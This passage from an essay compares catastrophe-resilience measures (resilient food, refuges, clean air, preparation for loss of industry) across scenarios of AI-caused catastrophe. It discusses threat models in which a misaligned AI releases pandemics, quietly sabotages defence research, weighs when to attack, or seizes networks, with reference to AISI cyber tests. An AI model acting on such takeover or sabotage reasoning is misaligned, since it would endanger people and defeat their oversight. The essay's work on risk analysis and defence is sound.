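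The table puts the long-term estimates in the same units. The estimates don't all use the same kind of average, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Measure | Source | Cost per 0.01 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient food, whole programme | Denkenberger and colleagues' reply | $2 million |
| Pilots of resilient food | Rethink Priorities | $260 million |
| Donation to a resilient-food organisation | Impact List | $780 million |
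| Bunker against pandemics | Grilo | $3 billion |
| AI safety after the first $3 billion | Denkenberger, from the 2022 model | $250 million |
| AI safety in 2026 | Impact List | $120 million |

Buhl's figure for food is almost the same as the 2022 model's median figure for AI safety. Denkenberger said in the same discussion that outside analyses had put ALLFED's cost-effectiveness closer to that of AI safety. He also cited a review by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who strongly disagreed with ALLFED's numbers but thought the case for having an organisation in the field was fairly solid.

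Denkenberger argued that the effects of events since 2021 had roughly cancelled out. Advanced AI might arrive sooner, leaving fewer years in which a food plan could matter. But the war in Ukraine and the spread of AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and AI had made engineered pandemics more likely. AI safety was also going to receive far more than $3 billion, especially counting the salaries of safety researchers at AI companies, so each extra dollar spent on it would achieve less.

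His claim is plausible under the paper's assumptions. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar for AI safety buys a tenth as much after $30 billion as after $3 billion. If powerful AI made food plans irrelevant after 10 years instead of 75, their benefit in Sandberg's model would fall by a factor of 7.5, nearly matching the tenfold fall for AI safety. In the survey model, going from 20 years to 10 would only halve the benefit, so food plans would become more cost-effective relative to AI safety.

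But shorter timelines usually come with a higher estimate of AI risk. If that estimate rose from 5.4% to 20%, AI safety would become almost four times as valuable, and the two changes would no longer cancel in Sandberg's model. Much of the new money may also pay for safety work that companies need in order to sell their products, which could leave other useful research unfunded.

The earlier companion study, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues' *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (2021), similarly compares AI safety with preparation for a long failure of electricity and the production that depends on it. One model, based partly on a poll at an effective altruism conference, gave 88% confidence that the 30 millionth dollar spent on this preparation was more cost-effective than AI safety. Sandberg's model gave 50%. Both gave about 99% for the next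 dollar, when almost nobody had spent anything on the problem. The authors still considered AI safety more important overall and thought it should receive more money in total.

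## Which measures would keep some value if AI were the cause?

Refuges and resilient food would have almost no long-term value if an AI already controlled the world, but AI could cause a catastrophe well before it had that much power. It might need a pandemic to defeat humanity, or it might help start a nuclear war or knock out electricity and computer networks. People might also fight over the technology before any AI did serious harm by itself. In all of these cases, the survivors might still decide what happened next, so keeping them alive could matter as much as it would after a disaster unrelated to AI.

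### An AI that needs a pandemic

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills everyone. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities, and its drones then kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) disputes this ending without addressing how soon such an AI might arrive.

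He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

Buterin relies on three defences against disease. Cleaner air, from filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light, might cut its spread fourfold. Devices that detect infections immediately might cut it threefold, because people would isolate sooner. Strengthening the immune system might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, the three estimates give an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

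He says this would stop every airborne disease that exists today, even measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. Without vaccination, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. After a tenfold reduction, each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, so measles would keep spreading. Getting the full product of the three factors also requires nearly everyone to adopt all three defences.

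An attacker could still infect many people directly. If each case causes R further cases on average, and R is below 1, an attack that directly infects N people will eventually infect about

N ÷ (1 − R)

For a disease with an R of 15, an 18-fold reduction lowers R to 0.83, and the total number of people infected is six times the number infected directly by the attacker. If the attacker infected 100,000 people directly, about 600,000 would be infected in all, instead of most of the world. To kill everyone, the AI would have to reach nearly everyone itself, which would be much harder to do in secret.

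Buterin concedes that these defences don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, though he doubts that either could win as suddenly as the scenario describes. He also sets three conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He is unsure whether the first condition would be met. He is more hopeful about the other two, because developers could use AI to find bugs before releasing software, and people could use their own AI to check what they are told.

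A team at RAND also concluded that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that they examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, not whether it would try. They judged engineered pandemics a plausible route. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, since the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Refuges and closed island borders would add to this obstacle. They would do little against the other route the team considered possible, in which an AI secretly arranged the production of very potent greenhouse gases and made the whole planet too hot to live on.

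Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and carry on without human support after society collapsed. The last condition matters most for a refuge, because an AI that still needed human technicians could not spend years looking for survivors.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns the public about such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would be in no hurry once humanity had lost control. This is a good reply if the AI has already taken control, but a weaker one if it needs a pandemic to take it, because a failed attack would alert everyone while people could still respond.

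### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that real events would probably be messier than his scenario and that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, but he doubts that anyone would be able to prepare. He expects that by the time of the attack, the leading companies will have absorbed or crushed their rivals. The only AI systems able to invent the defences would then be misaligned, and would have a reason to sabotage that work. He fears that even a rival with a trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, commenting under the post, thinks a six-month lag would be tolerable because taking over the physical world would take years.

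Another commenter, Abram Demski, objected that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. If so, no list of defences can show that people would be safe. But an AI with many good ways to win doesn't need a pandemic, so the objection applies mostly to an AI that is already close to dominant. Blocking one option could decide the outcome against a weaker system that has only a few.

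Demski also pointed out that the AI could produce poor versions of any defence that stood in its way. Davidson suggested that a company could check for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts write their own list. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that would work, and that the staff would never agree on what the gaps meant.

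This dispute is a reason to buy simple equipment early. A respirator made before the AI existed can't contain a flaw the AI put there, and it has no software to hack. Disease detection is more exposed because it depends on computers and networks, but it is also hard to do without. Participants in a biological-threat exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series ranked better surveillance and early warning as the capability they needed most. A detection system meant to work against an AI should therefore include laboratories that can repeat a test and report the result by a route the AI can't alter.

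A commenter called Viliam expected fewer than 1% of people to prepare, and thought an AI could keep a list of them and kill them by other means. This is a serious problem for private bunkers, but less so for clean air in ordinary schools, offices and homes, because the list would then include most of the population. But someone has to pay for the filters in time, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that people would. He asked why, if defence keeps pace with attack, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that other chatbots induce.

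### Could the defences deter or delay an attack?

Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI in a powerful position from attacking at all. He doesn't claim that humanity would fare well in a biological war with an AI.

Whether this works depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose complete control is worth 100 to it, its present position is worth w, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing. If P is the chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only when

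P × 100 > w

If w, the value of the AI's present position, is 90, the AI needs a better than 90% chance of success to gain by attacking. Defences that lowered that chance, P, from 99% to 80% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. If the AI expects people to shut it down soon, w might be only 5, and even a 10% chance would be worth taking. People could raise w by offering the AI something in return for cooperation. Davidson was fairly hopeful about such deals. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter under Kokotajlo's post, favoured trying them but thought people were unlikely to offer enough.

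An AI that expected to become stronger would wait, so deterrence might only delay its attack. If people had a 10% chance each year of discovering the misalignment in time to act, a five-year delay would give them a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5). In Kokotajlo's scenario, though, the company and the government both trust the AI. The yearly chance of discovery might then be close to zero, and the delay would mainly help the AI.

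The AI might also not need to kill everyone, because it could kill a small share of the population and threaten the rest until they gave in. Clean air and respirators would make the threat less frightening, but people might still surrender to avoid heavy losses. A refuge for 150 people would have no effect on that decision.

### A nuclear war that AI helps to start

The book chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* outlines six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. For example, an automated warning system might report an attack that wasn't happening. A government that found an AI inside its command network might also fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

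If AI started a nuclear war, soot would block sunlight just as it would after any other nuclear war. Rationing, relocated crops and seaweed would be as useful, and shelters would protect people from fallout just as well. A government can therefore prepare for nuclear war without knowing how likely AI is to start one. If AI adds to the risk of war, the food plan becomes proportionally more valuable.

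If an AI started a nuclear war, some people would probably survive and need food. Vermeer's team considered an AI that somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not kill everyone.

If automated systems sped up a crisis, people would have less warning, and a shelter under their own building would be more useful than a better one an hour away. If the war began with cyberattacks, electricity might fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. That would stop production of the factory-made foods but not of the relocated crops.

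An AI might also start a war on purpose, but an accident or a misjudgement seems more likely, because an AI that still depended on human industry would be destroying what it needed. If an AI survived the war with its own industry and robots, food would still keep people alive, but they would be in a very poor position to stop the AI.

### When electricity or networks fail

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with simulated networks. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed a separate test on industrial control systems, which run power plants and factories, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network first, according to The Decoder's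 *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May the model had completed that test too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a better-defended test network with no planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building and securing the test, and described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

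These models attacked because AISI told them to, with their safeguards switched off. There were no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Zero Energy imitates a research company, and the industrial test had only seven steps. These results don't show that an AI could shut down a country's electricity grid, let alone keep it off for months. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cited that year's International AI Safety Report for the view that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The December results came later but don't contradict that view.

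*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on how a government might respond to something worse. In four two-hour runs, about 50 people in all, including current and former American officials, played the president's security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents, whose goals were unknown, had caused the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun to take over factories.

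The players wanted very different responses depending on who was to blame. If China had attacked, they would prepare for war, but if an AI had, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks. Some steps made sense either way, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but thought the government had little ability to do so. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far, and they wanted secure communications and backup systems in place beforehand. The exercise helps find gaps in planning, but it is not evidence about how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario.

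People might cause an infrastructure failure themselves to stop an AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines specialised AI tools, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. The last two would deprive billions of people of services they depend on. Denkenberger and colleagues list high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, extreme solar storms and coordinated cyberattacks among the events that could cause a loss of industry.

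### Preparing for a loss of industry

After an ordinary blackout, engineers restart the power stations and reconnect the grid. If an AI were still present in the control systems, engineers would have to clean or replace those systems first, or the failure would happen again. Physical damage would take longer to repair, since replacing a large transformer can take more than a year even when factories are working. Preparation therefore has to cover outages lasting from a few days to several years.

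Water is the most urgent need. Relief agencies commonly plan for at least 15 litres per person per day, for drinking, cooking and basic washing. A city of a million people would need 15,000 tonnes a day, or 500 loads in 30-tonne tankers, and the tankers would soon run out of fuel. Keeping generators, fuel and manual controls at the waterworks would be better. Households could store enough water for the first few days, but after that they would need wells with hand pumps and a way to disinfect the water.

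Communications come next, because people need to know where to find water and food. Mobile phone masts typically have backup batteries that last a few hours. Shortwave radio can reach hundreds or thousands of kilometres without cables, masts or satellites, and a small set can run on a solar panel. An AI could imitate an official's voice, so operators would need a way to check who was speaking, such as code words printed in advance.

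Food would be less scarce than in a nuclear winter, because the sun would still shine. If the loss of fertiliser, pesticides and machinery halved the harvest, the crops that now go to animals and biofuel would still supply 1,400 kilocalories per person per day, which is half of today's 2,800 and two-thirds of what a person needs. People would also have half the crops they now eat directly. Moving the food would be the hard part. Maize in an American silo can't feed a city a thousand kilometres away if no trains or trucks are running, so many people might have to move closer to the farms.

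Farmers would also need another source of power. Denkenberger and colleagues say that earlier technical work found ways to save nearly everyone after a worldwide loss of industry, including a return to animals for farming and transport. A rough calculation suggests there are enough animals. An acre (0.4 hectares) was traditionally the area a pair of oxen could plough in a day, so a pair could plough 16 hectares in a 40-day season. The world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 94 million pairs, or 188 million animals, and the world has some 1.5 billion cattle, eight times as many. But hardly any cattle in rich countries have ever pulled a plough, and few farmers there own a plough that an ox could pull. Training the animals and making ploughs, harnesses, seed drills and scythes would take months, and the tools would have to be ready before the next planting season.

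Governments could prepare much of this cheaply. They could store designs on paper, test whether local workshops can make the tools without grid power, and keep enough finished tools to start the first farms. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that planning for a loss of industry would cost about $40 million on average, not including stockpiles for whole countries.

Preparing to rely on oxen, hand pumps and printed manuals is unusually well suited to a catastrophe caused by AI, because an AI that had only taken over computers would have no direct way to interfere with them. An AI with enough drones or robots could still attack the people using them.

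It could also help people stop the AI. A government that expects mass deaths after three days without the internet will hesitate to shut the internet down, and a hostile AI could exploit that hesitation. If people could manage without it for two months, the government would have far more time to find infected systems and restart from clean copies. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice on a smaller scale after the December tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it told organisations to make sure they could isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

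### Turmoil around the arrival of AI

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. The journalist Karen Hao reported the remark in her book *Empire of AI*, and people have since cited it as a sign that AI developers expect to hide from the AI they build.

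Sutskever gave a different reason. According to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), he thought governments around the world would want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. One researcher who was present said Sutskever was among a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture", so not all his colleagues understood the bunker as a practical security plan. Sutskever was not reported as saying that a bunker would protect anyone from the AI.

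A bunker could protect a few dozen scientists from a raid or a missile for days or weeks, though a government that controlled the area could wait outside. The bunker would do nothing for the public.

Most people would face other dangers in such a period, such as riots, strikes, failed payment systems or a limited war between countries competing over AI. Two weeks of food, water and medicine at home would help with nearly all of these. Some governments already encourage such stockpiles for other reasons. According to a recent Fortune headline, Britain is urging families to stockpile food and water, and the Pentagon has ordered its bases to plan for 90 days without the grid. Factory-made resilient food and sealed refuges would add very little unless the turmoil led to a nuclear war or a pandemic.

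### Reaching AI in better condition

Measures against war, famine and disease might also reduce the risk from AI indirectly. A society that avoided collapse would still have regulators, safety researchers and governments able to negotiate with one another when it built very powerful AI.

On the other hand, a collapse that destroyed the chip industry would delay powerful AI. Buterin thinks superintelligent AI would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years instead of three, and less dangerous still in thirty. But the collapse would also do terrible harm, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

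Resilience could also make governments less careful. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a competitive national AI strategy. But leaders of a country that can cope with failures might deploy AI in power stations or weapons sooner than they otherwise would, because they have less to fear from each failure. To keep the benefit of resilience, they would have to use backups to let them switch off doubtful systems rather than to justify installing them.

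The ratings in the table are judgements based on these arguments and do not come from a model. They assume each measure is ready in time and works as designed. "High" means the measure could save a large share of the people at risk or help them stay in control, and "low" means it would help few people or add little to what they would have anyway. In the last column, a measure may keep some people alive for a while, but it would hardly ever lead to recovery.

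| Measure | AI needs a pandemic | AI contributes to a nuclear war | Electricity or networks fail | Turmoil around AI | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators and clean indoor air | High | Low | Low | Low | Almost none |
| Early detection of pathogens | High, if the AI can't alter the results | Low | Low | Low | Almost none |
| Sealed refuge | Medium, if the AI can't search for it | Low, since others would survive | Low | Low | Almost none |
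| Ordinary shelters and bunkers | Low without filters and quarantine | Medium, against blast and fallout | Low | Medium, for a few people | Almost none |
| Food and water stored at home | Medium, so that people can stay in | Medium, for the first weeks | High for short failures, low for long ones | High | Almost none |
| Relocated crops and seaweed | Low | High | Low, since ordinary crops still grow | Low | Almost none |
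| Factory-made resilient food | Low | Medium, if enough industry survives | Almost none | Low | Almost none |
| Preparation for loss of industry | Medium, if many workers are ill or at home | High | High | Medium | Almost none |
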